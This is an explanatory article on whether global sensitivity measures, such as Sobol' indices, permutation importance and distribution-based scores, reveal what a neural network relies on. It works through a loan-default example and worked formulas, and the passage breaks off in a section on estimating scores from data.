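# Do global sensitivity measures show what a neural network relies on?

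## What it means for a network to rely on an input

Global sensitivity analysis is a family of statistical methods that score how strongly each input of a mathematical model bears on its output, over the whole range of inputs rather than at one point. Engineers and environmental scientists developed most of these methods to study computer simulations. Machine learning researchers now apply them to neural networks, usually hoping to learn which inputs a network relies on. Whether a score shows this depends on what "relies on" means, and people use the phrase in at least four senses.

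A trained network is a fixed function f that takes a list of inputs X and returns a prediction f(X). The same inputs typically give the same prediction, so the randomness comes from the data. Each row of a dataset contains inputs and a label Y, the true outcome that the network should predict. Statisticians treat these rows as draws from a joint distribution, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and label taken together. It determines how often each combination of values occurs, if at all. The joint distribution is a property of the population and does not depend on the network.

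### Four questions about a loan model

Suppose a bank trains a network to predict from income and postcode whether an applicant will default. One can ask four things about the postcode:

1. *Association with the label.* Do people in some postcodes default more often than people in others?
2. *Association with the prediction.* Do the network's predictions differ between postcodes across the dataset?
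3. *Reliance.* Would an applicant's prediction change if only the postcode changed and the income stayed the same?
4. *Contribution to accuracy.* Would the network predict worse without the postcode?

A small invented population shows how far the answers can differ. It has 100 applicants, split between two districts:

| | Higher income | Lower income | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 | 0.14 |
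| South | 10 | 40 | 0.26 |

Higher earners default 10% of the time and lower earners 30%, wherever they live. The network has learned these rates, so it predicts 0.1 for a higher income and 0.3 for a lower one, whatever the postcode.

Default is nearly twice as common in South as in North (26% against 14%), so postcode is associated with the label. It has the same association with the prediction, because low incomes are concentrated in South. But the network does not rely on postcode. Changing North to South on any form while keeping income fixed does not change the prediction, and shuffling the postcode column would not reduce accuracy.

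The difference matters legally and morally. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) matches common fairness criteria to different notions of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race, so it concerns the attribute's association with the prediction. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar predictions, so it concerns the function itself. If postcode were the protected attribute here, the network would violate demographic parity but satisfy individual fairness.

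### The statistical terms

The same table illustrates most of the vocabulary of sensitivity analysis. The *conditional expectation* of the prediction given the postcode is the average prediction among applicants who live there, which is 0.14 in North and 0.26 in South. The *variance* of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean. Predictions in this population average 0.2 and each differs from that by 0.1, so their variance is 0.01. The two district averages each differ from 0.2 by 0.06, so their variance is 0.0036. Postcode therefore accounts for 36% of the variance of the predictions, even though the network does not use it. Sobol' indices are shares of variance of this general kind.

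The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, gives the probability that the output is at or below a given value. At a predicted risk of 0.2, the CDF is 0.5 for all applicants, 0.8 for those in North and 0.2 for those in South. Another family of measures scores an input by the size of the gaps between the overall CDF and the CDF for each group, so it can detect a change in the shape of the distribution even when the average and variance stay the same.

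*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if X follows a bell curve centred on zero and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. A label can also be independent of each input alone but not of the inputs together. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin alone is independent of the label, but the two coins together determine it.

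An explanation can also be *local* or *global*. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 0.3, and often uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. A global explanation concerns behaviour over the whole dataset. A local explanation can miss reliance that appears only when the input changes by a larger amount. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradients for ten images of a handwritten zero in a small image network. On the images that the network classified with most confidence, the gradients were close to zero because the output had levelled off, but gradients at points between a baseline image and the digit were large. Ten images is a small sample, but the problem is general, because a function that is flat at one point can be steep elsewhere.

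### Where the answers part

A model can rely on an input that is associated with neither the label nor the prediction. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, prove this with the model f = x₁ − x₂, on data where the two inputs are always equal and the label is unrelated noise. The model predicts zero for every row, and neither input carries any information about the label or the prediction. But changing one input alone changes the prediction by the same amount, and shuffling one input triples the model's average squared error, from 1 to 3. This rise in error doesn't show that the input carries information about the label. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance scores, warns that measures built on prediction error are not equivalent to measures of statistical dependence.

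A simple example shows that a network can also ignore an input that is associated with the label. Suppose income determines the average loss on a loan, while self-employment affects only how widely losses vary around that average. Self-employment is then associated with the label, but a network trained to minimise squared error estimates the average, and the best possible one ignores self-employment. Ewald and colleagues use an example of this type to show that an input can be relevant to the outcome even if it scores zero for an optimal model.

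"Without the input" is ambiguous too. It could mean keeping the network and shuffling the column, or removing the column and training a new network. In the loan population, the original network has an average squared error of 0.150. Shuffling the incomes raises it to 0.170. A new network trained on postcode alone could reach 0.156, because postcode partly stands in for the missing income. Shuffling tests the network the bank has, while retraining tests whether the remaining data could make up for the loss, which depends on the joint distribution of the variables as much as on any network. The two tests differ most when two columns are exact duplicates. A function that averages them relies on both, but a model retrained without either one of them can be just as accurate.

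Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the shuffling test into a formal quantity. They divide a model's expected loss after scrambling an input by its expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. They call this ratio "model reliance". The name can be confusing because the ratio measures how much an input contributes to accuracy, which requires the true labels, whereas reliance in the loan example depends only on the function.

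Fisher and colleagues argue more broadly that equally accurate models can use quite different inputs, so they compute the range of the ratio over all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and found that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not its dominant factors. They used kernel-based models and left the computation for neural networks as an open problem. Still, one cannot tell from a neural network's accuracy which of several correlated inputs it uses.

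Answering the four questions does not establish what causes what in the world. Typing a higher income into the form intervenes on the network's input, whereas giving the applicant a raise intervenes on the applicant and affects their savings, address and much else. We cannot work out those effects from the predictive model alone.

### Which question matters

Researchers have long disagreed about which of these things an explanation should report. The dispute has mostly concerned Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could become known. The method has to fill in the inputs that are still unknown. It can draw them independently of the known ones, which breaks the correlations, or from their distribution given the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that the two versions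 coincide only when the inputs are mutually independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that breaking the correlations is right for explaining a model, and that the alternative rests on a misconception.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say the answer depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They then reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, following either an importance ranking that broke the correlations between features or one that kept them. The ranking that broke the correlations lowered the predicted odds of default far more. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because the correlation-breaking score equals the change that the reset produces,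 so it is better read as an illustration than as a new finding.

In a second test, they simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The ranking that kept the correlations recovered more of the 40 genes, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A measure of association may therefore be more useful to a biologist looking for genes to test next, but an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model does with the form needs a measure of reliance.

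One objection to this notion of reliance, raised in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), is that people often cannot change one feature at a time. A loan applicant who takes a better-paid job in another city changes income and postcode together, so a score that holds one fixed while moving the other describes a change this person will never make. The objection is fair when the aim is to advise applicants. It is weaker when the aim is to audit the network, because an auditor wants to know how the network uses the postcode whether or not applicants can change theirs.

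### From simulation models to machine learning

The methods predate the dispute by decades. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) suggest that the field began in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio for quantities with a non-linear relation. The 36% in the loan example is a correlation ratio. Ronald Fisher worked on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. As computers became more widely available in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers began to run designed experiments on simulations instead of fields and laboratory samples. Chemists started using an early variance-based method in the 1970s, and modellers of nuclear waste disposal ran benchmark comparisons from the late 1980s. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out the full variance-based framework in 1993.

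The global approach was distinctive because it varied all inputs at once over wide ranges. Changing one input at a time around a single setting cannot reveal effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Tarantola and colleagues report that one-at-a-time methods are still the dominant practice in nearly every discipline.

Machine learning developed largely apart from sensitivity analysis, and Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that it reinvented many of the same ideas as a result. In 1948, Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition of a function into terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups, which is the basis for Sobol' indices. The same approach reappeared in machine learning in 2001 as partial dependence, a curve of the average prediction as one input varies, and later as "functional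 ANOVA", often among people who didn't know of the earlier work. Shapley values entered both fields within a few years of each other. Scholbeck and colleagues conclude that interpretable machine learning can be seen as sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning. On that view, a trained network is a function with inputs and an output like any other, so the existing tools apply to it.

One condition is harder to carry over from simulations to networks. The analyst of a simulation can usually choose the inputs and spread them evenly over the whole space, but a network learns from data whose inputs depend on one another and may leave large regions of the space empty. Scholbeck and colleagues accept that predictions in such regions accurately describe what the model does, but they doubt the value of explanations that reflect no real process. Vannucci (2026) writes in *Learning Global Sensitivity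 Indices from Observational Data* that classical variance-based analysis assumes one can evaluate the mechanism repeatedly under a designed sampling scheme. A network meets this assumption because anyone with access to it can feed it any row they like. The process behind the labels does not, because the bank cannot change the district an applicant lived in and observe the resulting label.

Sensitivity analysts have names for the different purposes of a score. "Factor prioritisation" aims to find the most important inputs, "factor fixing" aims to find inputs that can safely be held constant, and each has suitable indices. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that machine learning has no agreed definition of the true importance of an input, and that scores from different methods are often not comparable. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) argue in *The future of sensitivity analysis* that sensitivity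 analysis, too, is still defined by method rather than by purpose.

A score of 0.36 for postcode has no meaning unless it is clear which of the four questions it is an answer to. The way a measure is built rules out some of them. For example, a Sobol' index computed on predictions does not use the true labels, so it cannot by itself show how an input affects accuracy. It is harder to tell whether a measure reflects reliance or only association with the prediction, because that depends on the joint distribution of the inputs as well as on the formula.

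## Sobol' indices when the inputs are independent

Postcode was not used to make the predictions in the loan population, but it accounted for 36% of their variance because people in North tended to earn more. If income had been independent of district, the average prediction would have been the same in both districts and postcode's share would have been zero. Sobol' indices are easiest to interpret when all the inputs are statistically independent of one another. An analyst can make the inputs independent by drawing each one separately, although the resulting rows may look quite unlike a network's training data.

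### Splitting a function into effects

Sobol' indices rest on Hoeffding's decomposition, also known as the ANOVA decomposition (short for "analysis of variance"). Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write it out for three independent inputs:

f(X) = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₁₂ + f₁₃ + f₂₃ + f₁₂₃

One builds the terms from the smallest upwards, subtracting at each stage what the smaller terms already cover:

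1. The constant is the average output: f₀ = E[f(X)].
2. A single-input term is the average output once that input is known, minus the constant: f₁ = E[f(X) | X₁] − f₀.
3. A pair term is the average output once both inputs are known, minus everything smaller: f₁₂ = E[f(X) | X₁, X₂] − f₁ − f₂ − f₀.
4. The last term, f₁₂₃, is whatever remains.

Take the function f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is zero, so f₀ = 0. Once X₁ is known, the average output is X₁, so f₁ = X₁. Knowing X₂ alone does not change the average, because X₃ is as likely to be +1 as −1 and the product averages to zero. So f₂ = 0, and f₃ = 0 for the same reason. Once X₂ and X₃ are both known, the average output is 2X₂X₃, so f₂₃ = 2X₂X₃. The other terms are all zero.

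Independence makes these terms uncorrelated. Each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. Of any two terms, at least one contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of the output. Here X₁ contributes 1 and 2X₂X₃ contributes 4, so the output's variance is 5.

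Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of inputs. If both values are equally likely, each product contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance, so the contributions 1² and 2² can be read directly from the formula. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut to study trained networks.

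### First-order, interaction and total indices

A Sobol' index is a share of this variance. The first-order index of input i is the share due to its single-input term:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The interaction index Sᵢⱼ is the variance of the pair term fᵢⱼ divided by Var(f). *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) describes it as the proportion attributable solely to the interaction, beyond what the two inputs contribute individually. The total index adds up the shares of every term in which the input appears. It also equals the average variance that remains when all the other inputs are known, as a share of the whole. Writing X₋ᵢ for all inputs except i:

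Tᵢ = E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f)

For f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, the only non-zero interaction index is S₂₃ = 0.8, and the others are as follows:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.8 |

The total indices sum to 1.8 because the interaction counts once for X₂ and once for X₃. A total index does not identify which inputs interact. For example, T₂ = 0.8 and S₂ = 0 imply that X₂ acts only in combination with other inputs, but not that it interacts with X₃.

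A zero first-order index is therefore no evidence that a network ignores an input. Flipping X₂ always changes the output by 4, while flipping X₁ changes it by only 2, yet X₂ has a first-order index of zero because its effects are positive half of the time and negative the other half, so they average to zero. An input with a positive first-order index, however, must affect the output, because under independence the first-order index can never exceed the total index.

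The indices also depend on the distribution of the inputs, so they can change even when the function does not. Suppose X₃ is +1 nine times in ten instead of half the time. The effects of X₂ no longer cancel, and its first-order index rises from 0 to 0.51. The total index of X₃ falls from 0.8 to 0.29, because X₃ now varies less. Sobol' indices reported for a network therefore describe the network together with the sampling distribution.

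### What a zero total index proves

With independent inputs, a total index of zero means that the function does not depend on Xᵢ, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. If Tᵢ = 0, then Var(f | X₋ᵢ) averages to zero over the settings of the other inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so it must be zero for essentially every setting. At each such setting, redrawing Xᵢ leaves the output unchanged. Because Xᵢ is independent of the other inputs, the redraw covers its full distribution, not just the values that tend to accompany that setting. So f(X) equals E[f | X₋ᵢ], which does not involve Xᵢ. Conversely, if the function does not depend on Xᵢ, no variance is left once the other inputs are known, so Tᵢ = 0.

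Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) call this the zero-independence property in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*. An example in *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) illustrates it. The function is x₁ − 2x₂, and the data contain a third input, x₃, that the function does not use. If all eight combinations of zeros and ones are equally likely, the total indices for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Independent sampling removes any association between x₃ and the inputs the function uses, so only the function can affect the score.

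The qualification about probability zero matters only if the sampling misses some inputs of interest. For instance, a network's output might depend on a pixel only at brightness levels that the analyst never samples, and the pixel's total index would then be zero.

A small total index is weaker evidence than a zero, because the index averages over the whole distribution and is therefore poor at detecting effects that are large but rare. Let f = X₁ + RX₂, where X₁ and X₂ are +1 or −1 as before, and R is 1 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise 0. The total index of X₂ is about 0.0001, which most analysts would round to zero. But when R = 1, X₂ affects the output as much as X₁ does.

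### Estimating the indices

Nobody computes all the ANOVA terms of a large network, because d inputs give 2ᵈ − 1 of them besides the constant. The single-input indices need only a modest design:

1. Draw two tables, A and B, each with n rows and one column per input, filling every cell independently.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the network on A, on B and on every hybrid table.
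4. For each input, subtract the outputs on the hybrid table from the outputs on A, row by row. Square the differences, average them, and divide by twice the output variance.

The last step is the Jansen estimator of the total index, named after a 1999 paper. In the worked example, redrawing X₂ changes its sign half of the time, which changes the output by 4. The mean squared difference is therefore 8. Dividing it by 10, twice the variance, gives 0.8.

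The same runs also give the first-order index. Each output on B is multiplied by the difference between the outputs on the hybrid table and on A, and the average of these products over the rows is divided by the output variance. Table B and the hybrid table share only column i, so any covariance between their outputs must come from that input. In *Machine learning metamodelling for global sensitivity analysis*, Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026) note that newer estimators of the first-order index outperform this one, but they consider Jansen's formula the best practice so far for the total index.

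With p inputs, the design takes n(p + 2) runs. For 10,000 rows and 13 inputs that is 150,000 runs, which could take too long with a slow simulation but takes little time on a small network. Herren and colleagues point out that networks are quick to run but often have hundreds or thousands of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so 10,000 rows would require about 1.5 billion runs.

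Sometimes the analyst cannot set the inputs and must use existing samples. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates first-order indices this way for analog neural networks, one with about 10,000 input parameters and another with about 200,000. Higher-order indices need far more samples because estimating them requires dividing up the joint space of several inputs. The lack of higher-order indices is a serious gap because first-order indices miss interactions, which, according to the paper, are expected to be important in these networks.

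The estimates are averages over random draws, so their sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the worked example, with 1,000 rows and the output variance taken as known, the estimated total index of X₂ has a standard error of about 0.025. The estimated first-order index of X₂ has a standard error of about 0.04, and because the true value is zero, the estimate will be negative about half the time.

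The Jansen estimator works better for an input the network does not use, because every difference is then exactly zero and so is the estimate, whatever the sample size. But an estimate of zero does not prove that the network does not use the input. In the example with the rare switch, 1,000 rows would give X₂ an estimated total index of exactly zero about 95% of the time.

### The link to shuffling

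The Jansen estimator works because of a simple identity, which also connects Sobol' indices to the shuffling test. Fix every input except Xᵢ and draw Xᵢ twice. The two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Averaging over the settings of the other inputs gives

E[(f(X) − f(X′))²] = 2 E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] = 2 Var(f) Tᵢ

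where X′ is X with input i redrawn. Shuffling a column in a large table is practically the same as redrawing it. So the mean squared change in a network's predictions after a shuffle, divided by twice their variance, estimates the total index.

Permutation importance usually refers to a slightly different measure, the rise in prediction error after a shuffle. The two measures agree if the network has learned the true average label for every combination of inputs. The loan network had learned these averages, and shuffling the incomes raised its squared error by 0.02. This is exactly twice the variance of its predictions, because income determines them completely.

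Permutation importance and the total Sobol' index can disagree when the network is imperfect. Suppose the label is X₁, but the network has fitted noise and predicts X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average squared error is 1. After X₂ is shuffled, each prediction is still off by +1 or −1, so the error remains 1 and the permutation importance of X₂ is zero. But X₂ accounts for half of the variance of the predictions, so its total index is 0.5. An auditor who wants to know what the network relies on is therefore safer comparing its predictions before and after shuffling, without using the labels.

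Yeste and colleagues checked the identity on three hydrologic models, which simulate how rain becomes streamflow and have 5, 9 and 13 adjustable parameters. The output was a score for how well the simulated flow matched two decades of measurements at a river in northern Germany, and they repeated this for three rivers. They drew the parameters independently from uniform distributions. In one model, the second of two soil depths has to exceed the first, so they sampled the difference between them instead.

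They first computed total indices from the hydrologic models directly, with 10,000 rows per table. Then they trained a neural network, a random forest and a linear model to imitate each hydrologic model, using only the 10,000 runs in table A, and measured permutation importance on the imitations. The neural network had two hidden layers of 100 units. For the river they describe in detail, it explained 98.7%, 99.9% and 99.9% of the variance in the three models' scores. Its permutation importances reproduced the ranking and relative size of the total indices with minor discrepancies, and the random forest did about as well. The linear model explained only 26% of the variance for the 13-parameter model, where its importances deviated most from the total indices.

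Since the identity is a theorem, the experiment tests how well the networks imitate the models. Only a network that copies a function closely inherits its total indices. Using networks also saves computation, requiring 10,000 runs of the largest hydrologic model instead of 150,000. The result is limited evidence about networks in general. The team measured the fit on the training rows, arguing that the goal was to imitate the model on those rows, not to predict new ones. The inputs were few and independent by design, and the paper is a preprint.

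Hahn and colleagues got a similar result earlier with a simulation of radioactive waste leaking from a disposal site. They trained a network on 50,000 runs of the simulation, which has 12 independent inputs. The network's largest total indices were 0.66 for the flow rate of a stream and 0.63 for the speed of water through the first layer of rock. These two inputs also ranked highest in earlier studies of the simulation itself.

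### Mean dimension

The total indices can also summarise how much a network combines its inputs. Their sum is the function's *mean dimension*, which is the average number of inputs per ANOVA term, weighted by each term's share of the variance. The two are equal because a term with k inputs counts towards k total indices. In the worked example, 20% of the variance comes from a term with one input and 80% from a term with two, so the mean dimension is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. A function that only adds up the separate effects of its inputs has a mean dimension of 1, and the maximum is the number of inputs.

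Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, measured the mean dimension of a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. The network takes 784 pixels as input, so its decomposition has more than 10²³⁶ terms, but the mean dimension requires only 784 total indices. They sampled the pixels independently in 13 ways, including random black and white, random greys and resampling each pixel from real images. For the network's ten raw scores, one per digit, the mean dimension was always between 1.35 and 1.92. At 1.92, terms with 100 or more pixels can account for at most about 1% of the variance. The raw scores are therefore much closer to a sum of effects that each involve few pixels than the network's architecture might suggest, at least on these images. Images with independent pixels look like static or a blurry smear rather than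 digits, and Hoyt and Owen acknowledge that real images occupy only a tiny part of the input space.

They also found that the sampling scheme affects precision. Comparing many altered rows with the same baseline row saves runs, but one unusual baseline then pushes all the total indices up or down together. For a product of d standard normal inputs, this design is only about 3/d as efficient as one that never reuses a run. The shared error matters less for ranking inputs, because subtracting one index from another partly cancels it. For the digit network, the best scheme changed pixels in sequence, so that each image differed from the previous one in a single pixel.

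Hahn and colleagues compared larger image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated a mean dimension of 2.97 for LeNet-5 (a small early design), 5.55 for the 121-layer DenseNet and 7.91 for the 101-layer ResNet. Within the ResNet family, the mean dimension rose from 6.14 at 18 layers to 7.65 at 50 and then levelled off. It also grew during training. These estimates are less reliable than those for the digits. To deal with correlated pixels, Hahn and colleagues varied principal components, which are linearly uncorrelated combinations of pixels but can still depend on one another. Some of their layer averages for LeNet-5 are as low as 0.79. No function of independent inputs has a mean dimension below 1, so dependence between the components or sampling error must have distorted the estimates.

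A high mean dimension does not by itself show that a network has learned anything complicated. Hahn and colleagues gave an untrained network random weights and 200 independent inputs. Its mean dimension was 1.86 with the ReLU activation function and 1.05 with tanh.

Demyanenko and colleagues fed networks of increasing size independent inputs of +1 and −1 and measured their mean dimension. It peaked where the network was just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, close to where the error on new data also peaked, and fell as the networks grew further. They derived the peak mathematically for a two-layer model with a random first layer, and observed it in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the latter two, they deliberately mislabelled 20% and 15% of the training images, respectively, which makes overfitting more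 likely.

The fully connected network was also most fragile where the mean dimension peaked, in that changing a correct prediction took the fewest random pixel flips there. Measuring the mean dimension needs no data, so Demyanenko and colleagues propose it as a warning sign of overfitting. It may work well for that purpose, but it is a single number for the whole function and cannot identify the inputs responsible. Identifying them requires the individual total indices. When the researchers mapped these indices by pixel, a large part of the image centre dominated in networks near the peak, whereas fewer pixels stood out in smaller and larger networks.

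### Logits, probabilities and classes

A classifier has several outputs to analyse. It first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. Sobol' indices can differ between the logits, the probabilities and the prediction, even for the same network and inputs.

Consider a two-class network with a single logit, X₁ + X₂ + X₃, where each input is again +1 or −1. The probability is a smooth S-shaped function of the logit, and the network predicts the first class if the logit is positive. By symmetry, all three inputs have the same indices:

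| Output | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| Class | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

The logit has no interactions. The class has strong ones, because an input can change a majority vote only if the other two disagree.

The effect was much larger in Hoyt and Owen's digit network. When they resampled pixels from real images, the mean dimension was less than 2 before the softmax step and ranged from 2.83 to 36 after it. With random greys, the estimate after softmax for the digit 1 was 4,109, which is impossible for a function of 784 inputs. The probability of a 1 hardly varied on such images, so calculating the estimate meant dividing by a variance close to zero. The choice of output also changed which pixels appeared important. When they resampled pixels from images of zeros,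 a spot left of the centre had a high total index for the probability of a zero but a much lower one for the logit.

The choice of output can even reduce an input's total index to zero. If the logit is 3X₁ + X₂, the total index of X₂ is 0.1 for the logit, about 0.014 for the probability and exactly 0 for the class, because X₂ is never large enough to change the logit's sign. All three values are correct. The zero means that the predicted class does not depend on X₂, but the logit and probability still do.

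With more than two classes, an input can also affect a class's probability without affecting its logit. An input that raises only the "cat" logit has a total index of zero for the "dog" logit, but it lowers the probability of "dog" because the probabilities must sum to 1. An applicant who receives only a yes or no may care most about the predicted class. Someone looking for any use of a protected attribute should examine all the logits, since an attribute that affects none of them cannot affect the probabilities or the predicted class.

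## Measures that compare whole output distributions

A first-order Sobol' index measures how much the average output changes with an input, but an input can affect the output a great deal without changing that average. Suppose the output is Y = X₁Z, where X₁ is 1 or 3 with equal probability and Z is an independent standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). The average of Y is 0 for both values of X₁, so the first-order index of X₁ is 0. But Y exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws when X₁ is 1 and about once in 6 when X₁ is 3.

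The total Sobol' index does detect X₁, with a value of 0.2, but estimating it usually requires running the model on new combinations of inputs. An analyst who has only a table of inputs and outputs can instead compare whole output distributions.

### An average distance between distributions

These measures share one formula, which Plischke and Borgonovo (2020), in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, write as

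ξᵢ = E[ζ(P_Y, P_Y|Xᵢ)]

Here P_Y is the distribution of the output over the whole population, P_Y|Xᵢ is its distribution among cases that share a value of input i, and ζ is some distance between the two. The measure is the average of this distance over the values of the input, weighted by how often each value occurs. Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023) call it a probabilistic sensitivity measure in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*. They require only that the distance is never negative and is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. The output Y can be either a network's prediction or the true label.

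The first-order Sobol' index fits the formula if ζ is the squared difference between the two means, divided by the output variance. This ζ fails the second requirement because it is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ. The measures below use distances that meet this requirement.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between two CDFs. In the example, the overall CDF lies halfway between the CDFs for X₁ = 1 and X₁ = 3. Its gap from either one at output y is therefore ½[Φ(y) − Φ(y/3)], where Φ is the standard normal CDF. This gap is largest at y ≈ 1.57, where it equals 0.12. Both values of X₁ give the same distance, so the average is also 0.12.

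PAWN, which Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener introduced in 2015, is the best-known measure of this type. It computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for several values or intervals of an input and summarises the results by their mean, median or maximum. Only the mean matches the formula above. The Python library SALib uses ten intervals by default and reports all three summaries. According to its documentation, the median is the usual choice.

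The choice between maximum, mean and median can matter a lot. Suppose an input affects the output only in its top tenth, where it moves the output completely out of its usual range. The distance is 0.9 in that interval and 0.1 in each of the other nine, because the overall distribution includes the unusual outputs. The maximum is 0.9, the mean 0.18 and the median 0.1. With 1,000 rows and ten intervals, an input that has no effect at all would score about 0.08 by chance, so this input could easily look like one with no effect if judged by its median.

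The *Kuiper distance* adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. In the example, the conditional CDF lies at most 0.12 above the overall CDF and at most 0.12 below it, so the Kuiper distance is 0.24.

The *Cramér-von Mises distance* uses the gap at every output value instead of only the largest. It squares the gaps and averages them over the distribution of the output:

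E[∫ (F_Y(y) − F_Y|Xᵢ(y))² dF_Y(y)]

For a continuous output, this cannot exceed 1/6. Multiplying by 6 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where X₁ scores 0.04. The rescaled quantity is also the value that a correlation coefficient published by Sourav Chatterjee in 2021 approaches in large samples. To compute Chatterjee's coefficient, one sorts the n rows by the input, replaces each output with its rank rⱼ, and compares neighbouring rows:

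1 − 3 Σ |rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ| / (n² − 1)

If the output is a smooth function of this input alone, neighbouring rows have similar ranks and the coefficient is close to 1. If the input and output are unrelated, the coefficient is close to 0.

*Borgonovo's delta* compares probability densities, the curves whose area over a range is the probability of that range. It is half the area between the overall and conditional densities, averaged over the input's values. That half-area equals the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of outputs. In the example, the difference is largest for the interval from −1.57 to 1.57, which contains 88% of outputs if X₁ is 1, 40% if X₁ is 3 and 64% overall. Both conditional probabilities differ from the overall one by 0.24, so delta is 0.24.

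*Mutual information* uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the conditional and overall probabilities. For X₁ it is 0.27 bits. X₁ amounts to a coin flip, which carries one bit, so observing Y provides about a quarter of the information needed to identify X₁. Borgonovo and colleagues note that a 2021 study used mutual information to score the inputs of a neural network that imitated a complex system.

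| Measure | Score of X₁ when Y = X₁Z |
|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 0 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (PAWN) | 0.12 |
| Kuiper | 0.24 |
| Cramér-von Mises, rescaled | 0.04 |
| Delta | 0.24 |
| Mutual information | 0.27 bits |

These measures are on different scales. Plischke and Borgonovo prove that for a continuous output, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure never exceeds the Kuiper measure, which never exceeds delta. If a single input fully determines the output, the Kuiper measure and delta both equal 1, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure equals only 0.75 if the output always rises or always falls with that input. Mutual information has no upper limit, and is infinite when a continuous output depends on one continuous input alone. Scores can therefore be meaningfully compared only between inputs scored with the same measure.

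### What a zero means

The score is zero exactly when the input and the output are statistically independent. It averages distances that cannot be negative, so it can be zero only if the distance is zero for essentially every value of the input, which means the output has the same distribution whatever the input's value. Conversely, independence makes every distance zero. Borgonovo and colleagues call this the zero-independence property and prove it for any distance that meets their two requirements. The property can fail if a median over intervals replaces the average, because the median can be zero even though the distributions differ in some intervals.

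A zero from a measure that compares whole output distributions means only that the input, taken alone, gives no information about the output. A total Sobol' index of zero shows more, because it rules out any use of the input when the inputs are independent.

Comparing whole distributions detects changes in spread or shape that the first-order index misses, but it can still miss inputs that matter only in combination. One example is the product Y = X₁X₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Y is +1 half of the time whether X₁ is +1 or −1, so its distribution doesn't depend on X₁, and X₁ scores zero on every measure in this family, as does X₂. Yet flipping either input always flips the output, and both total Sobol' indices are 1.

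If the inputs are independent of one another, an input that the function does not use is also independent of the output, so any input with a positive score must affect the output. This inference is not valid when inputs are correlated. In the loan population, the CDFs for North and South each differ from the overall CDF by up to 0.3, so postcode has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov score of 0.3 for a network that does not use it.

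### Estimating a score from existing data

The formula calls for the output's distribution at each exact value of the input, but a table rarely contains many rows with the same value of a continuous input. The usual solution is to group similar values:

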